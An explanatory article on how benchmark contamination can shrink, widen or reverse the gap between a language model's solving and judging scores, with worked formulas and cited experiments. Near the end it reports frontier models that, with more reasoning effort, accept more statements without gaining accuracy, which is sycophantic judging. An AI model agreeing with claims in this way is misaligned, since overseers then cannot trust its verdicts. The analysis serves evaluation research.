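# How Benchmark Contamination Affects Measured Generation and Judging in Language Models

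## What is being compared, and what can leak into training data?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this by training on very large collections of text. Researchers measure a model's abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems published with reference answers. A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the model has not seen the problems before. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test material in the training data, verbatim or reworded. This material may include problems, answers, worked solutions, or proposed solutions already graded by someone.

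Most research on contamination concerns a model's own answers. But researchers also use benchmarks to compare how often a model solves problems with how often it can tell whether someone else's solution is right. Contamination can inflate both measurements, though not necessarily equally.

### One problem, two tests

In the first test, the model writes a solution to a school problem such as this one: a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 43 pencils; how many remain? A correct solution is 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 43 = 17. A grader checks the final number against the answer key. The generation score is the share of problems the model answers correctly.

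In the second test, the model receives the problem and a candidate (a proposed answer or solution) and has to label the candidate right or wrong. One candidate might be "5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 43 = 17" and another "5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 43 = 27". Judging accuracy is the share of candidates the model labels correctly.

Chance level is close to zero on the first test, because a guessed number is almost never 17, but it is 50% on the second, where a guess picks between two labels. Judging accuracy can also mislead when most candidates are right or most are wrong. If 80 of 100 candidates are right, a judge that approves everything scores 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by averaging the share of right candidates that the judge accepts and the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. The judge that approves everything then scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is chance level.

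The generation–judging gap is judging accuracy minus generation score on the same problems, although some studies define it differently. A model that solves 60% of the problems and labels 75% of the candidates correctly has a gap of +15 percentage points. A positive gap does not by itself show skill at judging, because a model that solves nothing and labels candidates by coin flip still gets 50% of the labels right, which gives it a gap of +50 points.

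Researchers in AI oversight care about the gap because much of current training relies on judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a training method in which people state which outputs they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model trains against the predictions. Nobody has to write the ideal answer. Many oversight proposals are based on the hope that this will keep working on harder tasks, where people or weaker models would check work that they could not have produced. That requires judging to be easier than solving, and the gap is a rough test of whether it is. But if a model judges well only because it recalls the answers, its accuracy is no evidence of how well it would judge problems that nobody has solved yet, which are the ones oversight would need it for.

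### Four kinds of leaked material

Earlier work used coarser categories. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguished inputs leaked alone from inputs leaked with their labels, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguished leaked annotation guidelines, raw text and annotations. A four-way split is more useful for comparing solving with judging, because the "label" in a generation test is the answer to the problem, while the label in a judging test is the verdict on a candidate.

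**The problem text alone.** Suppose a training corpus contains the pencil problem but not the number 17. Both tests present this text, so familiarity with the wording could help a little with either, but the measurements cover only answering. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, adding to the training data either the test texts alone or the texts with prompts and answers. On SQuAD, a reading test scored by word overlap with the reference answer, the score was 9.1 with no leak, 9.8 with the texts alone, and 11.5 with prompts and answers included. On a sentiment task, the texts alone helped more, raising accuracy from 48% to 55%, compared with 51% when labels were included. These models were barely competent at the tasks, so the direction of the results is more informative than the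 exact numbers.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion for mathematics and science questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) included benchmark questions in a short phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question and is rewarded according to its attempt, but never sees a reference solution. The resulting scores did not differ significantly from those after training on clean questions.

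**The problem with its answer.** A model trained on the pencil problem together with its answer, 17, can produce the number without doing the arithmetic. It can also judge a candidate without doing the arithmetic, by comparing the candidate's last line with the memorized 17. This answer matching labels both of the candidates above correctly. It also accepts a third candidate, "5 + 12 = 17, so 17 pencils remain," which reaches the right number through nonsensical reasoning. Accepting that candidate counts as an error only if the study labels candidates by their reasoning rather than by their final answer.

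Storing an answer and using it are separate steps, and *Data Contamination* (2022) measured each. It measured storage by checking whether a model, after pretraining, gave the correct label of a leaked example the highest probability. It measured use by how much better the model did on leaked examples than on unleaked ones after training for the task. The paper tested classification, not the judging of candidates, but the distinction probably carries over. A model could memorize an answer and use it only when generating or only when judging.

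When **full worked solutions** leak into training data, a model can reproduce the memorised text line by line. A judge could compare each line of a candidate answer with the solution it remembers, which should help most when both use the same method. Again, the experiments measure only generation. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored near the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. Scores fell back to the baseline when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, so the models had memorised the texts rather than learned the methods.

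Models already capable of the task seem to need much less. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on benchmark questions with worked responses from a stronger model. Its average score over six benchmarks was 8.8 points higher than after the same kind of fine-tuning without those questions.

**Candidates with their right-or-wrong labels.** A dataset might contain the pencil problem, the candidate ending in 27, and the label "incorrect". A model trained on it could recall the label. Generation may also improve, since any candidate labelled "correct" is also a worked solution. This is the only kind of leak that affects the judging test first, and it can occur wherever researchers publish labelled judging data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* describes a corresponding category, annotation contamination, and argues that it completely invalidates an experiment when the leak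 includes the test portion.

### Why the same problems do not mean equal contamination

Using the same problems for the generation and judging tests does not cancel out contamination, because the test items differ. A generation item consists of a problem and its answer, while a judging item consists of a problem, a candidate answer and a verdict. If the problems and answers have been online for years but the candidates were sampled or rewritten for the evaluation, the model may have seen all of the generation item and only part of the judging item. A leaked file of graded candidates could produce the reverse.

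The two tests also make different demands on memory. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a multiple-choice test only requires a model to give the correct option more probability than a few short wrong ones, whereas a written solution has to follow the memorised text for tens to thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). They found that models easily strayed from that text. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 (which makes the choice of each next token more random) cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, against about 2 for models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test set. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" is short, like a choice of option, so a faint memory might help more with judging than with writing. This is an inference from multiple-choice tests, and a judge still has to connect what it recalls to a candidate answer that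 it may never have seen.

The format in which a question leaks also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when free-form questions from SQuAD were converted to multiple choice before being added to the training data, the leak helped less than other kinds of leak did. For a second reading test, questions were converted from multiple choice to free form, and the leak helped more than most. A leak in question-and-answer form therefore may not raise scores on a question-and-answer test and a judging test by the same amount, so the measured gap between them can shrink, widen or change sign.

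### How test material gets into training data

Benchmarks leak into training data mainly through the web, because developers collect training text by crawling public pages and benchmarks are posted on public pages. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, traced individual matches in web crawls to several origins. Some benchmarks take their items from the internet, such as a test set built from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Problems from contests like this circulate on forums with solutions. Websites and quizzes also copy items from benchmarks, as happened with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Blogs and papers print benchmark questions as examples. Most of the matched questions appeared with their answers, but 11% to 30%, depending on the corpus, appeared without them, so both kinds of leak are common.

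Test data can also leak in during later training stages. Lambert notes that users paste test questions into chatbots, and that developers may then train on those conversations. He also lists popular fine-tuning sets that overlap with tests, including NuminaMath, which contains problems from MATH. Even a careful team can miss such an overlap. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, verbatim in the reinforcement-learning data of the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers report results on ZebraLogic. They have since corrected the error.

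Synthetic data is harder to trace. Developers now often have a model rewrite texts or problems in bulk. If these include a test item, its paraphrases enter the training data but share hardly a phrase with the original. A paraphrase of a word problem about pencils might keep the story and change the numbers, or keep the numbers and change the pencils to apples.

Spiesberger and colleagues also give the best recent estimate of how common such reworded copies are. They took all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text, and converted each piece into a vector that represents its meaning. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, they retrieved the nearest pieces of training text and used another model to judge whether each was equivalent to the problem. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the CodeForces problems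 and for every MBPP problem. They then ran standard filters on these equivalents, including the published procedures behind several well-known models, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

The estimate could be too low or too high. A 1% sample must miss many copies, but the definition of "equivalent" is broad enough to include a training problem that is more general than the test item or that supplies its key insight. Some of this is arguably practice and not leakage. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that has trained on thousands of GSM8K-style questions, and may solve the next one out of habit, from a model that has trained on the test questions themselves. The duplicates in Olmo 3's training data include both related problems and copies of test problems. They also come from a search of one open model and two coding benchmarks,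 and nobody can run the same search on a model whose training data is private.

### Why searches and behavioural tests cannot rule it out

The first obstacle to any overlap search is undisclosed training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the ten leading models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of their developers had disclosed the training data. Researchers can search public web crawls instead, but they can only guess how closely a crawl matches what a given model trained on. Match rates also vary a lot between crawls. Xu and colleagues looked for long verbatim matches and found 5.5% of sampled GSM8K questions in one crawl from early 2025 and 0.8% in the next. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they found 27.7% in one widely used training corpus. Exact matching misses every paraphrase, so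 a low match rate is weak evidence that a benchmark hasn't leaked.

High overlap estimates can also mislead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated that 52% of the Natural Questions benchmark overlapped with the training data, with virtually no effect on the score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives an explanation for some such cases. A manual check of overlaps in three datasets found that the source passages had leaked into the training data but the question-answer pairs had not.

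Behavioural tests look for signs of memorisation in the model's output, so they don't require access to the training data. Some check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a test item. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and tested three of the assumptions behind such methods. On data that models had trained on, the methods did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Most of these methods also performed near chance when the last stage of training had included test questions with worked solutions.

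This is partly because a leak also helps a model on similar questions that did not leak. Wang and colleagues found that contaminated models became more confident on similar questions they had not been trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles, and accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. A test that compares leaked items with unleaked ones, as *Data Contamination* did, would not have detected this effect.

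Another type of test hides part of a question and asks the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) applied a web search and a test of this kind to the same 513 MMLU questions. The search flagged 13.8% of them, while the restoration test flagged an average of 72.5% across six models. The restoration test surely flags some questions because the model guessed well, since a missing word often follows from the rest of the sentence. The web search misses any copy that the search engine did not return. Because the two results differ so much, neither method can show that a particular question is clean.

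Contamination is even harder to detect in judging tests, because these methods look for the problems and their answers. A search that matches the text of the question, like that of Xu and colleagues, cannot show whether a model has also trained on a particular candidate response or the verdict given to it.

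## How can contamination shrink, widen or reverse the gap?

Researchers rarely know which problems leaked, but they can calculate how a leak of a given size would change the generation–judging gap. The change depends on how many of the problems were in the model's training data and how much that exposure raised its generation and judging scores.

### The size of the distortion

Suppose a model met a fraction f of a benchmark's problems in training. Call these the exposed problems. Without any leak the model would have a generation score of G₀ and a judging accuracy of J₀, so the clean gap is J₀ − G₀. With the leak, it scores G₁ and J₁ on the exposed problems. If the exposed problems are as hard as the others, and the leak has no effect on the others, each measured score is a weighted average:

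measured generation score = (1 − f) × G₀ + f × G₁

measured judging accuracy = (1 − f) × J₀ + f × J₁

The measured gap is the second line minus the first. Subtracting the clean gap from it leaves the distortion:

distortion = f × [(J₁ − J₀) − (G₁ − G₀)]

The distortion in the gap equals the exposed fraction of the benchmark times the difference between the rise in judging accuracy and the rise in generation score. The gap shrinks if exposure raises the generation score more, and widens if it raises judging accuracy more. If both rise by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, even when both are badly inflated.

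In a hypothetical example, f is 30%, the clean generation score is 50% and the clean judging accuracy is 75%, so the clean gap is 25 points. Half of the candidates are correct.

Under heavy exposure, the model solves 95% of the exposed problems and labels 80% of their candidates correctly. Its generation score becomes 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 95 = 63.5%, and its judging accuracy becomes 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 80 = 76.5%. The measured gap is 13 points, about half the clean gap of 25. The formula gives the same change, 0.3 × (5 − 45) = −12 points.

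Under light exposure, the model solves only 52% of the exposed problems but labels 90% of their candidates correctly. Overall accuracy is then 50.6% for generation and 79.5% for judging, so the gap is 28.9 points, 3.9 points wider than it would be without contamination.

The generation figures are within the range that experiments have produced. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), a 1.6-billion-parameter model correctly answered 52% of unseen benchmark questions and 95% of those that appeared 144 times in its training data. Those questions were multiple-choice, but for written solutions, Schaeffer and colleagues found near-baseline scores at low copy counts, which resemble the light case. The judging figures have less evidence behind them, although *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models learned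 to judge invented facts before they could produce them.

The gap reverses when the distortion exceeds the clean gap. With the heavy case's rises of 5 and 45 points, a clean gap of 25 points reverses if f is above 62.5%. Whole benchmarks may rarely be that contaminated, but parts of them might be. Reddy M and Karmakar's web search flagged 13.8% of MMLU questions overall but 66.7% in philosophy. The heavy-case rises would shrink the 25-point gap to 19.5 points at the overall rate and turn it into −1.7 points at the philosophy rate. The philosophy figure is rough because the sample averaged only nine questions per subject.

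Rises of 45 points are also at the high end. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on six entire benchmarks, three times over, its average score rose from 42.5% to 53.3%. Here f is 100%, so there are no uncontaminated questions to dilute the effect, but the gap would still shrink by at most 10.8 points unless judging got worse.

### Raw accuracy or accuracy above chance

All of these gaps compare generation, where guessing scores near 0%, with judging, where guessing scores 50%. A common correction rescales judging accuracy as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that coin flipping scores 0% and perfect judging 100%. The formula can be derived by supposing that a judge knows the correct verdict on a share k of the candidates and flips a coin for the rest. The judge's accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 75%, for example, corresponds to knowing the verdict on half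 of the candidates.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) connects this quantity to Youden's J, an older statistic from diagnostic testing that equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. In the example, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy because half of the candidates are right, provided the mix is the same among exposed problems. The paper also shows that when an imperfect judge compares two models, the measured difference is, on average, the true difference multiplied by Youden's J. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 75% has a J of 0.5, so if one model truly solves 10 points more problems than another, the measured difference will average 5 points.

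Davidson and colleagues use a different correction. They subtract the score of the best constant guess, which is 50 points when half of the candidates are wrong, and leave the scale otherwise unchanged. A perfect judge then scores 50%. The three conventions give very different gaps for the same model:

| Illustrative case | Raw gap | Gap after subtracting chance | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
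| No contamination | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| Heavy exposure | +13 | −37 | −10.5 |
| Light exposure | +28.9 | −21.1 | +8.4 |

Subtracting chance moves every gap down by 50 points, so the distortion stays the same. Rescaling changes the distortion too, because it doubles every rise in judging accuracy:

rescaled distortion = f × [2 × (J₁ − J₀) − (G₁ − G₀)]

The two formulas can give opposite results for the same data, so two researchers could disagree about whether contamination shrank or widened the gap without either making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose exposure raises judging accuracy by 15 points and the generation score by 20. If f is 30%, the raw gap shrinks by 1.5 points and the rescaled gap widens by 3.

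Economists have the same difficulty with difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing how an outcome changed in two groups. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove that this assumption holds for every order-preserving change of scale only under restrictive conditions, such as when treatment was effectively assigned at random. No comparable condition links generation scores to judging accuracy, so any claim that contamination shrank or widened the gap needs to specify the scale used.

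### Ceilings and negative rises

Neither score can go above 100%, so if exposure never lowers a score, the raw distortion must lie between −f × (100 − G₀) and +f × (100 − J₀). In the example, these limits are −15 and +7.5 points. Contamination can shrink the raw gap by up to twice as much as it can widen it because the judging score started closer to 100%. Rescaling makes the limits symmetric, at −15 and +15.

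A ceiling can shrink the raw gap even when neither score reaches it. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, studied people's tendency to rate statements as truer when they have seen them before. In percentage points, the effect is usually largest for ambiguous statements, but the data are compatible with a constant effect on the probit scale, which stretches distances near 0% and 100%. If a leak worked like this and added one probit unit to both scores, generation on the exposed problems would rise from 50% to 84%, and judging from 75% to 95%. The raw gap on those problems would shrink from 25 points to 11, even though the leak helped both tests equally on the probit scale. *Discourse on measurement* is more sceptical about such comparisons in recall experiments. It argues that if recall rates show only the order of memory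 strengths, it is not meaningful to say that one memory faded faster than another. The same doubt applies to asking which test gained more from a memorised answer.

If a model has nearly mastered a benchmark, contamination can change the gap by only a few points. For example, if the clean scores are 90% and 95% and f is 30%, the gap can change by −3 to +1.5 points. But the clean gap is only 5 points, so the measured gap could still be off by more than half.

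These limits do not hold if exposure lowers a score, which can happen. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on known numbers of copies of test items, including some from WinoGrande, which asks a model to work out who or what a blank in a sentence refers to. Models that had seen items as multiple-choice questions but were tested on filling in the blank were less accurate on them than on unseen items, and accuracy fell further with more copies. Judging also changes the format for a model that has memorised questions with answers, so exposure might lower judging accuracy too. If judging accuracy on the exposed problems fell to 65% while the model solved 95% of them, the distortion would be 0.3 × (−10 − 45) = −16.5 points, beyond the limit of −15. At this f, the gap would reverse only if judging accuracy on the exposed problems fell below 37%, well under chance.

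### When a model judges its own answers

So far, the candidates could have come from any source. In many studies, however, the model judges its own samples, so exposure also changes which candidates it judges.

In the heavy case, with 1,000 problems and one sampled answer to each, the model solves 285 of the 300 exposed problems and 350 of the 700 others. Exposed problems account for 45% of the 635 right candidates but only 4% of the 365 wrong ones.

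A judge could score well above 50% without reading the candidates, by accepting every answer to a familiar (exposed) problem and rejecting all others. It would accept 285 of the 635 right candidates (45%) and reject 350 of the 365 wrong ones (96%), for a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Within each group of problems, however, its balanced accuracy would be exactly 50%, because it treats every answer in the group the same way. This judge cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and it scores higher overall only because the wrong answers are concentrated on unfamiliar problems.

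Balanced accuracy does not protect against this, and plain accuracy does so only by luck. In this example the judge labels 635 of 1,000 candidates correctly, which matches the generation score, so the raw gap is zero. If the benchmark were harder and the model solved only 30% of the unexposed problems, the generation score would be 49.5% and the familiarity judge would score 77.5%, a gap of +28 points. A judge that accepted every candidate would have a gap of 0, and one that rejected every candidate would have a gap of +1, so a check against constant guessing would not reveal the problem.

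Real models show this tendency, though it is unclear how close they come to this caricature. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias" in which models asked whether a conclusion follows from a premise are more likely to say yes if the conclusion probably appeared in their training data, whatever the premise.

Research that tries to predict whether a model's answer is right provides better evidence for the statistical side of the problem. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For a judge that only says "right" or "wrong", AUROC equals balanced accuracy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first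 question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, turns this into a general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. With one answer per problem, there are no such pairs, so λ is zero and the pooled figure reflects only comparisons between answers to different problems. A score that depends only on the problem can then do as well on the pooled figure as any other score.

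The effect can be very large. Bulut rebuilt a published method for predicting success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. At the fourth token, its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems but 0.496, which is chance level, within problems. The confounding factor was problem difficulty, and Bulut did not test for contamination. But familiarity would affect the AUROC over all problems in the same way, since it is also a property of the problem that predicts success.

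One remedy is to give the judge both right and wrong candidates for the same problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses per problem from each model and kept four right and four wrong ones where possible. The familiarity judge would score 50% on a balanced set like this. But the method yields the fewest wrong answers where exposure is heaviest. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time produces about three wrong answers in 64 attempts, and one that has fully memorised the solution may produce none.

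Another remedy is to measure how well the question alone predicts the outcome and subtract that. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) does this for methods that predict a model's factual errors, and concludes that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts such as the question's subject. In the worked example, a baseline with access to the question and the model's familiarity with it would score the full 70%, so none of the score could be credited to checking. A baseline that reads only the question text would miss some of this effect, because familiarity also depends on the model's training data.

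### Mixed exposure and harder problems

The formula treats exposure as all or nothing, but in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the largest model's accuracy rose with the number of exposures. It was 52% on unseen questions, 68% on those the model had seen 4 times and 82% on those it had seen 12 times. A real benchmark will contain a mixture of exposure levels, so the total distortion is the sum over all levels, each with its own fraction and its own pair of rises.

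These opposite distortions can cancel. In the illustrative numbers, the gap is 40 points lower on heavily exposed problems and 13 points higher on lightly exposed ones. If about 7.4% of the problems are heavily exposed and 22.6% lightly, the generation score rises to 53.8% and judging accuracy to 78.8%, so the gap stays at its no-leak value of 25 points. A normal-looking gap is therefore poor evidence that the benchmark is clean.

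The number of copies of a question in the training data also doesn't determine by itself how much a model's generation or judging score rises, because models forget. Bordt and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on increasing amounts of text. With about twice the amount usually recommended for that size, 12 repetitions of a question added 18 points, but with 15 times the recommended amount, the advantage was no longer detectable.

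The weakest assumption is probably that exposed problems are as hard as the others. Famous hard problems may attract more discussion online, and easy ones may get copied into more quizzes. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how such differences in difficulty affect a single score. It used pairs of models from the Hubble suite, differing only in whether they had trained on test items, and simulated tests of 500 items with 30% contaminated. When the contaminated items were a random selection, dropping them recovered the clean score. When they were the harder ones, dropping them left an easier test and a score that was too high. When they were easy, contamination changed little, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway.

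This problem affects the gap through both tests. Suppose the overall clean scores are still 50% and 75%, but the model would have scored only 20% and 65% on the exposed problems without the leak. Its clean scores on the rest must then be 62.9% and 79.3%. If exposure again raises the scores on the exposed problems to 95% and 80%, the measured gap is 7 points. Removing every exposed problem gives a gap of 16.4 points, still well short of the true 25. The "estimated performance gain" in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), defined as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on its clean part, has the same weakness. The difference between the two tests' estimated gains would put the distortion at −9.4 points, when it is actually −18.

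Wei and colleagues estimate the clean score in such cases by using a second predictor, trained on clean items, to predict what the model would have answered on each contaminated item. Correcting the gap would require an equivalent predictor for judging, which would have to account for the candidate as well as the problem, since judgements vary with both.

Finally, the formula leaves out the spillover to unleaked problems that Spiesberger and colleagues observed. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) reports the same effect in models trained on half of each benchmark, with every item in that half appearing five times. Average accuracy rose by 43% on that half and by 11% on the other. Wei and colleagues regard such spillover as generalisation and don't correct for it. That seems reasonable if the model has learned a method, but less so if it has learned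 the habits of one benchmark's question writers. Learning those habits inflates scores even on unexposed problems, and it distorts the gap on them if the habits help more with answering than with judging, or the other way round.

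## Does seeing a problem help a model more to answer or to recognise the answer?

Whether contamination widens or shrinks the gap between generation and judging scores depends on which score it raises more. Direct evidence shows that models need less exposure to recognise a single fact than to produce it. For worked solutions, the controlled experiments measured only generation, so any comparison with judging is an inference.

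### Recognition before recall

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. No model could have been trained on these facts before, so the researchers fully controlled exposure. They wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

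The training sentences stated the facts without any questions or verdicts, so their format favoured neither test. After every epoch (one pass through the training sentences), the researchers asked each model to produce the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge an answer shown with the question. They asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model that tended to reply "True" would gain no advantage.

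All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. Judging accuracy could be well above chance while the generation score was still near zero. With more epochs, both scores rose, and by the end of training the gap had closed in every model except the smaller Phi-4 model. It closed sooner in the larger models. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training sentences, could fall steadily throughout, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the gap opening or closing.

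A likely reason is that a verdict is shorter than a name like "Hoibalbali". Psychologists have long studied a similar difference between people recalling a name and picking it from a list.

The judging test was probably easier than most. The wrong pairings that the paper describes use real diseases, for example asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, because whether an invented drug cures some other invented disease has no definite answer. A model can reject these pairings from what it knows about the real disease. It might also accept the true pairing only because it has seen the two names together, without learning how they are related. Wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark are usually more plausible, so a model might need more exposure to a problem to recognise the correct answer.

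### After more training, and after a correction

Davidson and colleagues then trained the same models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The generation score on the invented facts collapsed. Judging accuracy fell more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer. The loss on the original sentences rose as the generation score collapsed, but judging accuracy stayed relatively high even as the loss kept rising.

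In another experiment, the researchers changed the answer to each fact, rewrote all of its training sentences to match, and continued training. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when judging, they accepted both. The new sentences didn't state that the old answer was wrong, and the researchers point out that real updates rarely do.

This could matter for benchmarks with corrected answer keys. A model trained on both the old and new keys might write the corrected answer but still accept the old one when judging. Contamination would then raise its generation score and lower its judging accuracy. The experiment did not test this with benchmark problems, where a model could also check a candidate answer by solving the problem.

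### Basketball scores in frontier models

Researchers outside AI companies can't control what the companies' models train on, so Davidson and colleagues chose facts that the web covers to different degrees. They used closing prices of the S&P 500 share index (high coverage), scores of NBA basketball games (medium), and winning lottery numbers (low), all from 2002 to 2024. They asked the model for each value, then asked it to judge the true value and an altered one.

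On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Its judging accuracy was therefore 34 points higher than its answering accuracy, or 18 points higher after rescaling judging accuracy so that chance is zero. The paper illustrates this with two people who claim different final scores, one of them correct. If the model judges both claims, it accepts only the true one 70% of the time, only the false one 2.4% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases.

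Partial memory probably explains some of this. The researchers made false scores by changing the true ones by 1 to 10 points, which can change who won. A model that remembers only the winner could reject some of these scores but couldn't produce the exact result. Similarly, a model that remembers only that the answer to a leaked mathematics problem was a fraction could reject a whole number.

Across topics and years, the results followed the order seen in the controlled experiment. For older and less covered events, the models could neither produce nor judge the facts. With more coverage they could judge but not reliably produce them, and with the most coverage they did well at both. Lottery numbers did not fully reach the last stage in any year. This evidence is weaker than that from the invented facts, because the researchers inferred coverage from the topic and the year. Share prices and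 lottery draws also differ in other ways, including how easy it is to guess a value close to the truth.

Some of the verdicts also had little to do with memory. Averaged over the three topics, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true statements but rejected only 64% of false ones. Raising its reasoning effort from low to medium left the generation score at 45%, but increased acceptance of true statements to 90% and reduced rejection of false ones to 61%. The smaller GPT 5.4 mini shifted further, accepting 91% of true statements and rejecting 43% of false ones. The extra reasoning made these models more willing to agree and barely improved their accuracy. In one published response about a 2002 lottery draw, the model accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the dataset they came from. In another response, the model judged that such specific numbers were probably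 fabricated.

### Three levels of exposure

Davidson and colleagues summarise their results as three regimes of exposure. In the first, a model has had too little exposure to a fact to produce or judge it. In the second, it can judge the fact but not produce it. In the third, it can do both. They studied single facts, so applying these regimes to a benchmark of reasoning problems is an inference. A model may also solve or judge such problems by skill, with memory adding to what it could do by skill alone.

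A simple model of this supposes that memory supplies the right answer on a share g of the exposed problems and the right verdict on a share v of their candidates, whether or not the model could have managed without it. On the rest, the model does as well as it would have without a leak. With clean scores G₀ and J₀, its scores on the exposed problems are then:

generation score = G₀ + g × (1 − G₀)

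judging accuracy = J₀ + v × (1 − J₀)

The table uses the clean scores from the earlier worked example, 50% for generation and 75% for judging. The values of g and v are made up to illustrate each regime, and an extra row covers a model that has had later training.

| Exposed problems | g | v | Generation score | Judging accuracy | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure | 0 | 0 | 50% | 75% | +25 |
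| Recognition without recall | 0.04 | 0.6 | 52% | 90% | +38 |
| Recognition and recall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | 97.5% | +2.5 |
| Recall mostly lost in later training | 0.1 | 0.6 | 55% | 90% | +35 |

If this is right, the gap between recognition and recall first widens as exposure increases, then shrinks as recall catches up. It could widen again if later training weakens recall faster than recognition.

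In the second row, the leak adds only 2 points to the generation score. A contamination check that compares generation scores on leaked and unleaked problems could easily miss the leak, even though judging accuracy on the leaked problems is 15 points too high. This is a serious weakness in gap studies that use a normal generation score as evidence that their problems are clean.

When memory helps equally often on both tests, g and v have the same value r, and both the raw and the rescaled gap on the exposed problems are (1 − r) times their clean values. This moves the gap towards zero but cannot reverse it. A positive gap can turn negative only if memory helps more with generation than with judging.

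The heavy-exposure case in the earlier worked example made that assumption. Its scores of 95% and 80% correspond to a g of 0.9 and a v of only 0.2. The results on invented facts are evidence against the assumption, since models that could produce a fact could generally recognise it too. If v were also 0.9 and 30% of the problems were exposed, the measured gap would be about 18 points, compared with 13 in the earlier case and 25 with no leak. A reversal would require a judge that doesn't use what it has memorised, perhaps because the candidate answer looks unlike the text the judge was trained on.

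### Worked solutions at controlled doses

Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on text that included copies of the MATH test set, which has about 1.4 million tokens. They kept the total amount of training text fixed at 20 tokens per parameter, so each added copy displaced ordinary web text. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the test set made up about 0.2% of the training text at 10 copies, where scores stayed near the baseline, and about 2% at 100 copies, where scores jumped to the maximum.

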